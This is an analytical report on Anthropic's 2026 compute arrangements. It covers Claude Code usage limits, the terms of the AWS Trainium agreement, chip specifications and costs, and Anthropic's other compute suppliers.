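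Anthropic might have held Mythos back for safety and also lacked the compute to serve it to everyone. But a company that is only short of compute can release a model to everyone at a high price or with a small allowance, which is roughly what Anthropic did in July with Fable 5, another large model. With Mythos, it chose who could use the model, which makes more sense if it was worried about misuse. The sceptics rely mostly on the timing, and Anthropic relies mostly on its own account of the risks.

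### How Anthropic raised the limits from May

On 6 May, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for the Pro, Max and Team plans and for Enterprise customers who pay per seat. It also stopped lowering Claude Code limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, six weeks after it had started. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, published by Anthropic, credits the increase to new capacity, mainly a SpaceX data centre that would give the company over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month.

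This is the clearest evidence that a compute shortage caused the limits, since Anthropic relaxed them as soon as it had secured more chips. Anthropic's post mentioned the April agreement with Amazon among other deals, but it linked the SpaceX capacity specifically to better service for Pro and Max subscribers.

Free users got none of this, according to 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*, but customers who paid by the token did benefit. On the lowest tier, Anthropic raised the number of tokens a customer could send to its Opus models each minute to 16 times the previous limit, and the number they could receive to ten times.

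Doubling the five-hour limit left the weekly limit unchanged. Subscribers who regularly reached the five-hour limit could now work for longer at a time, but those who already used up their weekly allowance would run out sooner. A week later, from 13 May, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes the increase as a temporary offer. Anthropic extended it to 19 August and then to the end of that month.

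### The limits by autumn

On 29 August, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise Claude Code's standard weekly limits by 25% from 14 September and keep the temporary 50% increase until then. In the same thread, it acknowledged that this was a 17% cut from what subscribers had at the time. If the standard limit was 100, they had been getting 150 since May and would get 125 from 14 September.

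News coverage led with the increase, as in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026). The software developer Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was bad news. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) argues that customers come to see a promotion as the product when it runs for four months with four different end dates. Anthropic did not attribute the cut to capacity. It promised other changes that would make subscribers feel they were getting more from Claude.

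Anthropic had meanwhile started setting different limits for different models. After repeatedly changing access to Fable 5 during its launch, the company settled on a permanent arrangement in July. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that Max and Team Premium subscribers got the model with about half the usual usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to use credits, and received $100 worth to begin with. Anthropic said it had released the model in stages because demand was unexpectedly high, so two months after the SpaceX deal it still could not offer its largest models as freely as the others.

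At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the $100 plan Max and the $200 plan Ultra. It removed the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers with verified accounts but did not change weekly allowances or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). These subscribers could then use a whole week's allowance in a day or two, including at peak times.

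Most other paying subscribers still had both limits in November. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* promises five times as much use as Pro, both per session and per week, with a separate weekly limit for Fable. The general rules no longer included a peak-hour reduction, but they allowed Anthropic to change the limits at its discretion to manage capacity.

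## What the April 2026 agreement commits each side to

On 20 April 2026, while Anthropic was still rationing Claude at peak hours, it committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 GW of capacity and to invest up to $25 billion. The companies' announcements gave few conditions. Amazon's quarterly reports and Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October and amended in November, gave more detail.

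### What Anthropic must pay

Anthropic committed to spend at least $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, according to the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November, as reported in Sean's newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It owes the money "regardless of actual usage", a phrase from the prospectus quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, called a true-up.

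If Anthropic buys only $95 billion of services from AWS by April 2036, it must still pay the remaining $15 billion of its $110 billion minimum as a true-up. This gives Anthropic a reason to send work to AWS before any supplier that charges only for use, at least until it reaches the minimum.

The size of a true-up also depends on how often the companies compare spending with the minimum. Suppose they compare every year, the minimum is $11 billion each year, and Anthropic spends $8 billion in the first year and $14 billion in the second. Anthropic owes another $3 billion for the first year and gets no credit for the extra $3 billion it spent in the second, so it pays $25 billion over the two years. If they compare only the ten-year totals, it pays $22 billion over those two years for the same services and is on pace to meet the minimum.

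Published accounts of the contract don't show which method applies, and Zinner mentions that the true-up has adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the prospectus. Rijo's (2026) list of them, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, includes financing agreements with AWS but no cloud contract, so outsiders have to rely on the prospectus's summary.

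Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to keep its promises, and doesn't fix it. The amended prospectus of 10 November kept this right, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Neither falling demand for Claude nor a cheaper chip from one of Amazon's rivals would let Anthropic cancel.

It is less clear what happens if Amazon delivers late. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft lets it cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but the published summaries of the Amazon agreement include no such right. Sean thinks all the cloud companies must deliver capacity before they are paid. That reading is reasonable because "regardless of actual usage" most naturally refers to chips that Anthropic leaves idle, not chips that Amazon never installs. But if Amazon disagreed, Anthropic would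 have to rely on the exceptions to the true-up or argue that the delay was a material breach.

The minimum averages $11 billion a year. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a year's minimum would cover a little over three months of spending at that rate. The total commitment is still large for AWS. Sean calculates that it equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business AWS had under contract at the end of September.

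### What Anthropic receives

The agreement covers three generations of Amazon's accelerators, Trainium2 through Trainium4. Anthropic also has an option to buy later generations as they become available, so it can see how good they are before committing. It will also use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Such processors run the software around a model, including the tests that an agent like Claude Code runs on a programmer's code.

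Besides supplying power and chips, Amazon has "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips" under the amended contract, according to its first-quarter report (Amazon, 2026). Amazon did not disclose what level of performance it had promised. Such a promise would protect Anthropic if the chips drew the agreed power but did less work than expected.

Some of the new capacity will serve customers in Asia and Europe, although neither company gave an amount. Chips closer to users shorten the wait for an answer, and some customers need their data to stay in their own region. Anthropic also said it would use some of the capacity for Claude on Bedrock, so the agreement doesn't reserve all 5 GW for training and Anthropic's own apps.

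AWS customers will also get the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, inside their AWS accounts. Companies on AWS could already use Claude through Bedrock, but only through Amazon's interface and without some of the platform's features. With Claude Platform on AWS, they will get Anthropic's console and keep their existing AWS bill, access controls and monitoring. A bank that has already approved AWS as a supplier, for example, would not need a separate contract with Anthropic. The day after the announcement, Anthropic edited its post to clarify that the service was "coming soon".

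AWS remained Anthropic's primary provider, but Anthropic did not promise to buy only from Amazon. In its announcement of the agreement, Anthropic also promoted Claude's availability on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

### What "up to 5 gigawatts" leaves open

Anthropic must pay at least a minimum amount, but the announcements give only a maximum for the capacity Amazon will supply. Supplying 3 gigawatts over the decade would still be consistent with "up to 5 gigawatts". The contract may well include firmer delivery targets, since some of Amazon's investment depends on delivery, but the companies have not published any.

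The phrase "up to" could mean that Anthropic is free to take less than 5 GW, that Amazon is free to deliver less, or both. In its announcement, Amazon warned that capacity and delivery dates were uncertain and listed energy prices and the supply of memory chips among the risks. Such warnings are routine, so this one doesn't show that Amazon expected delays. In its first-quarter results, Amazon reported that OpenAI had committed to use "approximately two gigawatts" of Trainium capacity, while Anthropic would secure "up to five". The firmer wording for OpenAI is weak evidence, but it would fit a contract that left more of Anthropic's capacity undecided.

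The spending commitment and the capacity may also cover different chips. Anthropic described the 5 GW as new capacity, which suggests it is in addition to the million Trainium2 chips Anthropic was already using. Amazon described the contract as an amendment to an existing one, so Anthropic's spending on those older chips may count towards the $110 billion minimum, which would reduce how much it has to spend on new ones.

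### Amazon's investment

Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares immediately and offered up to $20 billion more. According to Amazon's first-quarter report, the $20 billion is a facility, similar to a credit line. None of it was available at the start, but parts become available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute capacity, and Anthropic can draw on those parts at any time. In return, Amazon gets convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), or common stock if Anthropic has already gone public.

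Amazon's report ties the money to Amazon's deliveries, so a delayed data centre could leave Anthropic without the compute and some of the financing, though Anthropic might also need less money while it waited for the chips. The report is clearer than the other descriptions of these milestones. Amazon's announcement called them "commercial milestones", which could easily be taken for sales targets, and Zinner describes them as capacity milestones that Anthropic meets.

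Amazon invested another $5 billion before the end of June, when Anthropic raised its Series H round. This counted toward the $25 billion, because Amazon had an option to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any amount it invested that way would reduce the facility. Amazon appears to have used the whole option, since EconoTimes reports that $15 billion of the facility remained afterwards. The second $5 billion therefore probably did not depend on a delivery milestone.

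| Period | Amount | What Amazon received or would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | Convertible notes, some since converted into shares |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Series G preferred stock, without votes |
| Later in the second quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | Series H preferred stock, without votes |
| Not yet invested at 30 June 2026 | Up to $15 billion | Convertible notes, or common stock after a public offering |

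Amazon had thus invested $18 billion by the middle of 2026, and the total could reach $33 billion.

The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public. Anthropic (2026) expected to complete its offering on 20 November 2026, so the facility should expire around May 2029. The AWS contract runs for almost seven years after that, and chips Amazon delivers in those years will not release any more money.

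Anthropic also needs the facility less than it did in April. Its public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the stock, so Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. Amazon's remaining $15 billion is less than a fifth of that amount.

### The hidden milestones and the 12% cap

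The remaining money becomes available in steps of $5 billion, according to Zinner, so Amazon has to reach three more milestones to release all of it. Anthropic blacked out the capacity that triggers each step. Rijo reports that it also withheld its prices per pod (a large group of connected chips) and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. US securities rules allow a company to leave out details that it treats as confidential and that are not important enough to affect an investor's decision.

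Investors can therefore see that Amazon's money follows its deliveries, but not how many chips it takes to release $5 billion.

The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12%. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of its older notes, which pay no interest, because converting them into shares would have taken it above that limit.

The 12% cap on Amazon's stake doesn't stop Anthropic from drawing the remaining $15 billion. If the new shares would take Amazon over 12%, Amazon holds the excess as interest-free notes instead. Amazon can also waive the cap, so the cap does little to protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake. Anthropic created a class of non-voting stock, Class N, which it says is held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon's shares are Class N, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so a larger stake would give Amazon more of Anthropic's value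 but no more say in electing its directors.

Amazon valued the unconverted notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, more than 20 times what it had lent, because they can convert into shares whose price has risen greatly. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors could not explain why the difference was so large, though a borrower and a lender can use different valuation methods.

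If the notes matured without converting, Anthropic would owe Amazon only the original loan. Anthropic could repay it in cash, or Amazon could choose to deduct it from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Either way, Amazon would lose most of the notes' current value, so it has a strong reason to convert them before they mature. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares in its public offering, which reduced Amazon's percentage stake and may have made room for some of the notes to convert.

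### What the minimum would buy

Anthropic has not published what it pays for Trainium capacity, but the $110 billion minimum allows a rough estimate. If all 5 GW ran for the whole decade, the minimum would come to $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year.

OpenAI seems to be paying far more than Anthropic per gigawatt-year of Trainium capacity. According to Amazon's first-quarter report, OpenAI expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. If that money is for the roughly 2 GW of Trainium capacity in Amazon's results, OpenAI gets at most 16 gigawatt-years at a price of at least $6.25 billion each, nearly three times Anthropic's figure.

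This comparison is rough. OpenAI's capacity only starts to build up in 2027, so OpenAI will probably get fewer than 16 gigawatt-years and pay more for each than this comparison suggests. But some of its $100 billion may go to other AWS services, which would make the Trainium capacity cheaper.

Anthropic would need a discount of about 65% on OpenAI's price to get 50 gigawatt-years for $110 billion. It may well pay less than OpenAI, because it is a larger Trainium customer and helps Amazon improve the chips. But Amazon had little reason to cut its price that much when its chips were "in such hot demand", as its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put it.

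A better explanation is that the $110 billion was not meant to pay for 5 GW over the whole decade. The table shows what Anthropic would spend at OpenAI's price under different hypothetical delivery schedules. The third column shows the cost per gigawatt-year if Anthropic spent exactly the minimum.

| Capacity over the ten years | Gigawatt-years | Cost of each if Anthropic spends $110 billion | Total spending at $6.25 billion each |
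|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW throughout | 50 | $2.2 billion | $312.5 billion |
| Steady growth from zero to 5 GW | 25 | $4.4 billion | About $156 billion |
| 1 GW for eight years, then 5 GW for two | 18 | $6.1 billion | $112.5 billion |
| 1 GW throughout | 10 | $11 billion | $62.5 billion |

At OpenAI's price, the $110 billion minimum buys 17.6 gigawatt-years, or an average of about 1.8 GW. Anthropic could spend that much even if 4 of the 5 GW arrived only for the last two years. If the full 5 GW came early, Anthropic would spend up to $200 billion more than the minimum, which the announcement's "more than" allows.

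At this price, Anthropic would owe a true-up only if it used much less than the announced capacity. In the scenario in the table's last row, it would owe another $47.5 billion for services it had not used, unless one of the exceptions applied. The companies expected to have nearly 1 GW running by the end of 2026, and Anthropic will need substantially more than that to meet its minimum commitment. It would need somewhat less if the older Trainium2 chips also count towards the minimum.

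## Which chips the agreement supplies and when they arrive

The nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026 consists of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. AWS doesn't expect Trainium4 systems in production until the second half of 2027, so in April Anthropic committed to a chip it could not use for at least another year.

### Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4

Accelerators differ mainly in how fast they calculate, how much memory they have and how fast they can read it. The table gives these figures per chip. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

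| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | About 1.3 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops | About 7.6 petaflops (2025 target) |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | About 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 2.9 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second | About 24.5 TB per second |
| Most chips in one UltraServer | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

The Trainium3 figures come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), and the Trainium2 figures follow from ratios that AWS publishes. AWS advertises up to 4.4 times the performance of the previous generation, but it is comparing a 144-chip UltraServer with a 64-chip one, so each Trainium3 chip is about twice as fast as a Trainium2 chip.

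AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promised that Trainium4 would have twice Trainium3's memory, five times its bandwidth and ten times its speed at 4-bit arithmetic (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. In December 2025 AWS had promised six times the 4-bit speed but only three times the 8-bit speed (The Letter Two, *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available*, 2025). Claude's gain from Trainium4 will therefore depend on how much of the model can run at 4 bits without giving worse answers.

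AWS attributes part of the improvement to AI agents. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that agents ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in less than a week, work that used to take months, and made one important circuit 30% more efficient.

### What limits training and inference

Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that inference has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of this stage.

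Suppose a model has 60 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 60 GB. A Trainium3 chip needs about 12 milliseconds to read them, but only about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single user, the chip would generate about 80 tokens a second and spend nearly all its time reading weights from memory.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip reads the weights once for, say, 200 conversations. But the chip also has to store earlier results for every conversation, and it can run out of memory. With 60 GB of weights loaded, Trainium2 has 36 GB left for conversations and Trainium3 has 84 GB, enough for more than twice as many.

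Training is more like reading a prompt, because the chip processes long stretches of existing text at once. Arithmetic speed therefore matters most, along with the connections between chips. Switches in the newer Trainium3 UltraServer link all 144 chips to one another, and AWS dedicates separate cores to communication so that sending data doesn't interrupt the arithmetic.

On 1 December 2026 AWS also introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that has very fast built-in memory for generating answers. Amazon's own Ergo model generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on Trainium3SR. AWS offers Trainium3SR only in a limited preview, and the April announcements don't mention it.

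The agreement's Graviton processors run the software around Claude and can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. If the task is to fix a bug, an accelerator runs the model that writes the fix, and a Graviton processor can run the tests that score it.

### How many chips a gigawatt can power

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts Trainium2's power draw at about 500 watts. Trainium3 is twice as fast, but Amazon's claims about its efficiency conflict. AWS advertises four times the performance per watt of Trainium2 UltraServers, which would put Trainium3 at about 250 watts. Amazon elsewhere claims a 40% improvement over earlier generations, which implies about 700 watts. The estimate below uses 700 watts because it would be surprising for a faster chip with more memory to draw only 250.

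A data centre also has to power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. The table therefore adds an assumed 50% to the chip's own power for servers and networking, then an assumed 20% to that total for cooling and electrical losses.

| Power per chip | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 500 W | 700 W |
| Rest of server and network | 250 W | 350 W |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 150 W | 210 W |
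| Total | 900 W | 1,260 W |
| Chips per gigawatt | About 1.1 million | About 790,000 |

A gigawatt split evenly between Trainium2 and Trainium3 would power about 950,000 chips, but this estimate depends on the assumed overheads and power draw per chip. With overheads of 30% and 10%, a gigawatt would power 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. If Trainium3 draws 1,000 watts, a gigawatt would power only about 560,000 Trainium3 chips.

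Much of the later capacity will probably use Trainium4 or its successors, so multiplying by five doesn't give a useful total for the whole agreement. Garman said Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If he meant 4-bit arithmetic per watt, a chip with ten times the speed would draw five times the power. A gigawatt would then power only about 160,000 of these chips, but they would do twice as much 4-bit arithmetic as a gigawatt of Trainium3 chips.

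### The promised schedule

Anthropic gave several dates in April for the capacity due in 2026. The Trainium4 date is AWS's general one, not a promise to Anthropic.

| Date | Promised capacity |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | "Significant" Trainium2 capacity |
| By about 20 July 2026 | "Meaningful compute" |
| Later in 2026 | Trainium3 at scale |
| End of 2026 | Nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 in total |
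| Second half of 2027 | First Trainium4 UltraServers in production |
| No date announced | The rest, up to 5 GW |

The 2026 capacity is less than a fifth of the 5 GW maximum. The first two promises are too vague to check because Anthropic did not say how many chips would count as "significant" or "meaningful".

Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether the nearly 1 GW includes the million Trainium2 chips it already had. Those chips alone draw about 0.9 GW by the estimate above. Including them would leave almost no room for new ones, so the figure probably refers to new capacity. If so, Anthropic would roughly double its power from AWS in eight months, and its computing capacity would grow even more because some of the new chips are faster.

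### What Amazon had delivered by December 2026

Some Trainium3 capacity had reached Anthropic by October. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic was using both Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to run models through reinforcement-learning tasks. They don't say how many chips Anthropic had.

Amazon reported in its second-quarter results that Anthropic and OpenAI had made "multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments" to Trainium and that its chip business had passed a $25 billion annual run rate. These figures cover orders and sales, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's capacity was running.

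Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the third-quarter call that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). At that pace AWS would install about 1.6 million between 20 April and the end of the year, counting every make of chip and every customer. AWS also plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If the 1.6 million included GPUs at that rate, about 870,000 would be Trainium chips, slightly fewer than the 950,000 in an evenly split gigawatt.

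By this reckoning, Amazon could meet its target only if nearly all its new Trainium chips went to Anthropic. The target may have been easier to meet than that, because Amazon could have installed some of the Trainium2 chips before April and switched them on afterwards. OpenAI's Trainium capacity also doesn't start to build up until 2027. In April, Burke (2026) wrote in *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* that most Trainium capacity was already going to Claude.

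AWS made Trainium3 generally available on time, in December 2025, but large volumes may have come later than Amazon first hoped. In October 2025 Amazon expected fuller volumes in early 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, whereas the April announcement put Anthropic's large-scale Trainium3 capacity "later this year". Volumes may have slipped by some months, or Amazon may have supplied other customers first.

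None of this shows whether Amazon is on schedule with its deliveries to Anthropic, and on 5 December the year-end deadline was still more than three weeks away. By 30 June, Anthropic had drawn none of the Amazon investment tied to deliveries, but that doesn't show whether Amazon is on schedule either, because Anthropic can leave the money undrawn after Amazon reaches a milestone.

If a data centre is late, Amazon would struggle to replace it with spare capacity elsewhere. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in July Jassy said the company would still fall short of demand after spending that amount in 2026. By October, customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy also said Amazon could see its large capacity deals into 2029. This suggests that some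 customers will wait years for their gigawatts, but he did not say when Anthropic would get the rest of its own.

### Moving Claude to Trainium

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's GPUs and its programming platform, CUDA. To run a model on Trainium, engineers have to translate it into instructions for that chip, split it across many chips and check that its answers are still good. Its answers can change because different chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and small discrepancies can build up over the billions of calculations behind an answer.

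The simplest part of moving to AWS's chips has become much easier. Many researchers write models in PyTorch, which AWS used to support through an extra layer that made them restructure their training programs. Chen and Patel report that AWS now supports PyTorch directly, and that in principle a researcher can move much of a program by changing the name of the device it runs on. They ran into bugs when they tried this, and consider the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

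A company at Anthropic's scale also writes its own kernels, short programs that control how a chip performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. AWS provides a tool for writing kernels, the Neuron Kernel Interface. A good kernel fetches the next block of data while the chip is still working on the current one, whereas a poor one gives the same answer but leaves the chip idle while it waits for data. By improving a kernel, Anthropic can get more work from chips it already has, without waiting for a data centre.

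Engineers have to redo some of this work when a model's design changes. Designs change constantly in research, but a model serving customers stays much the same for months. Chen and Patel therefore think Trainium has historically suited inference better than experimental training, despite its name. Anthropic does train Claude on Trainium, but it probably finds the chips easier to use for a settled design than for early experiments.

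Amazon says Anthropic talks almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, about topics ranging from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. For example, if chips were often idle during Claude's training because they were waiting for data, Annapurna could give the next generation faster connections. Amazon (2026) also says it designs chips around customers' real workloads rather than benchmarks. Amazon doesn't identify a feature that Anthropic requested in either statement, so it is hard to judge how much influence Anthropic has.

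Anthropic won't have exclusive use of the chips it helps to improve. Amazon says other AWS customers benefit from Anthropic's feedback, and it plans to sell Trainium outside AWS from late 2027. Outside buyers could then compete with Anthropic for the chips. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) traces the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025 that moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a group reporting directly to Jassy.

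### Whether Trainium costs less

Jassy said in April that Amazon's chips offer "high performance at significantly lower cost". Some of the evidence comes from Amazon. The Letter Two reported that, when AWS launched Trainium3, the chip was said to be helping Anthropic and several other customers halve their training costs. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure combines Trainium with Graviton and covers every customer, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's savings.

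A SemiAnalysis benchmark provides better evidence. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed real coding-agent sessions and found that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator they compared except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives figures for the comparison with the GB300, Nvidia's previous generation.

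| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.05 | $2.31 |
| Wait for first token at peak performance (90th percentile) | 4.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, almost entirely because it was cheaper, since it was only 4% faster. It also took longer to produce the first token, which matters more to someone chatting with Claude than to a programmer who has left an agent running.

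The test used GLM, a model with 744 billion parameters, and Claude might give a different result. AWS engineers also taught the testers about the chip and helped validate their experiments. More importantly, the dollar figures estimate what it costs to own and run the hardware, not what AWS charges. Amazon could keep much of the saving as profit, and Anthropic has not disclosed what it pays.

Burke's estimate is less convincing. He calculates that Anthropic pays about $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with $40–50 billion to build a leading data centre. He gets the first figure by dividing the $100 billion commitment by the full 5 GW, although Anthropic could receive less capacity or spend more. He also compares ten years of cloud bills with the cost of construction. His employer, Futurum, discloses that it works for many technology companies.

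Anthropic also has to pay engineers to adapt Claude to Trainium, but it can spread that cost over many chips. At $1.05 an hour each, a million Trainium3 chips cost about $9.2 billion a year to own and run. Even a team of 200 specialists costing $1 million a year each would add about 2%. For a company renting a thousand chips, the same team would cost more than 20 times as much as the chips.

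## Anthropic's other suppliers of compute

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic also signed contracts with Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, SpaceX, AMD and several smaller cloud companies. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites a count by the news site The Information, which found that Anthropic had signed for 14.8 GW of compute between October 2025 and early September 2026. Amazon's 5 GW is about a third of that.

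The table compares the Amazon agreement with the largest of Anthropic's other compute agreements. The minimums and most of the exit rights come from Sean and Zinner's account of the prospectus. A dash marks a missing figure. Some rows probably cover the same chips, so the amounts can't be added together.

| Supplier | Signed | Chips | Power | Start and end | Money | Anthropic's right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
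| Amazon | April 2026 | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Only for a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix |
| Google, 2025 expansion | October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | More than 1 GW | – | – | – |
| Google, cloud contract | March 2026, amended up to October | TPUs | – | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Only for a serious breach that Google doesn't fix |
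| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | TPUs | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 | – | – |
| Google and others | – | TPUs | – | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |
| Broadcom, equipment leases | – | Probably TPUs | – | Five years | $161.2 billion | – |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | For an unfixed breach, or for blocks Microsoft hasn't delivered |
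| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Nvidia GPUs | 0.3 GW at the first site | May 2026 to 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 |
| AMD | July 2026 | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 GW | From the first half of 2027 | – | – |
| Nscale | August 2026 | – | 0.46 GW | Six years | $45 billion | – |
| Lambda | August 2026 | Nvidia GPUs | – | Six years | $35 billion | – |

### Google and Broadcom

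Google is the supplier most like Amazon, since it also designs its own accelerator, rents it out through its own cloud and has invested in Anthropic. The October 2025 expansion gave Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. On 6 April 2026, two weeks before the Amazon agreement, Anthropic announced another TPU deal with Google and Broadcom, which co-develops the chips. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the announcement gave no price. InterCapital puts the capacity at about 3.5 GW, arriving from 2027.

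The prospectus describes a cloud contract with Google on much the same strict terms as Amazon's, including a true-up. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October version and $121.3 billion in the November version, after the companies had amended the contract. Google's minimum is now 10% larger than Amazon's, and Anthropic has to spend it in a little over seven years instead of ten. That averages $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11.0 billion for Amazon.

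An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not tell whether that figure covered the same agreements. It may have included some of the TPU capacity that Anthropic has ordered for 2028 to 2031, which the prospectus lists separately at $125–150 billion. Google is only one of the suppliers of that later capacity. Anthropic leaves this capacity out of its table of contractual obligations because the cost depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and whether the suppliers meet certain conditions.

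Besides helping to develop TPUs, Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it part of the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts the leases at $161.2 billion. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover a quarter's rent by issuing Broadcom a note, a form of IOU, up to a total of $42 billion. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, so it can't spend the loan on anything else.

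Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note unpaid for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at 9% or $1.47 billion at 13%.

The 9% rate is high compared with Amazon's older notes, which pay no interest because Amazon hoped to gain from a rising share price instead. But a company whose revenue doubles in a quarter may be willing to pay 9% to defer its rent for a few years. By November Anthropic had more cash than it had expected in March, so it may never use much of the $42 billion.

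### Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic announced its agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia on 18 November 2025. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The plan covered up to 1 GW of Nvidia's chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

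The prospectus lists a minimum of $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the announced sum. The companies may have enlarged the order since the announcement, or the announcement may have covered only part of it. Anthropic signed with Microsoft before the spring shortage began, but the agreement did not ease the shortage because the spending period started in November 2026, a year after the announcement.

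Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, so Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered blocks could soon matter. Sean mentions the delay but doesn't link it to Anthropic's order.

### SpaceX

In May 2026 SpaceX, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had a finished data centre full of chips that it was willing to give up. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI's data centres by merging with xAI, his AI company. Colossus 1, the first one Anthropic rented, draws 300 megawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is 6% of the maximum in the Amazon agreement, but Anthropic could use it within weeks and promptly relaxed its usage limits.

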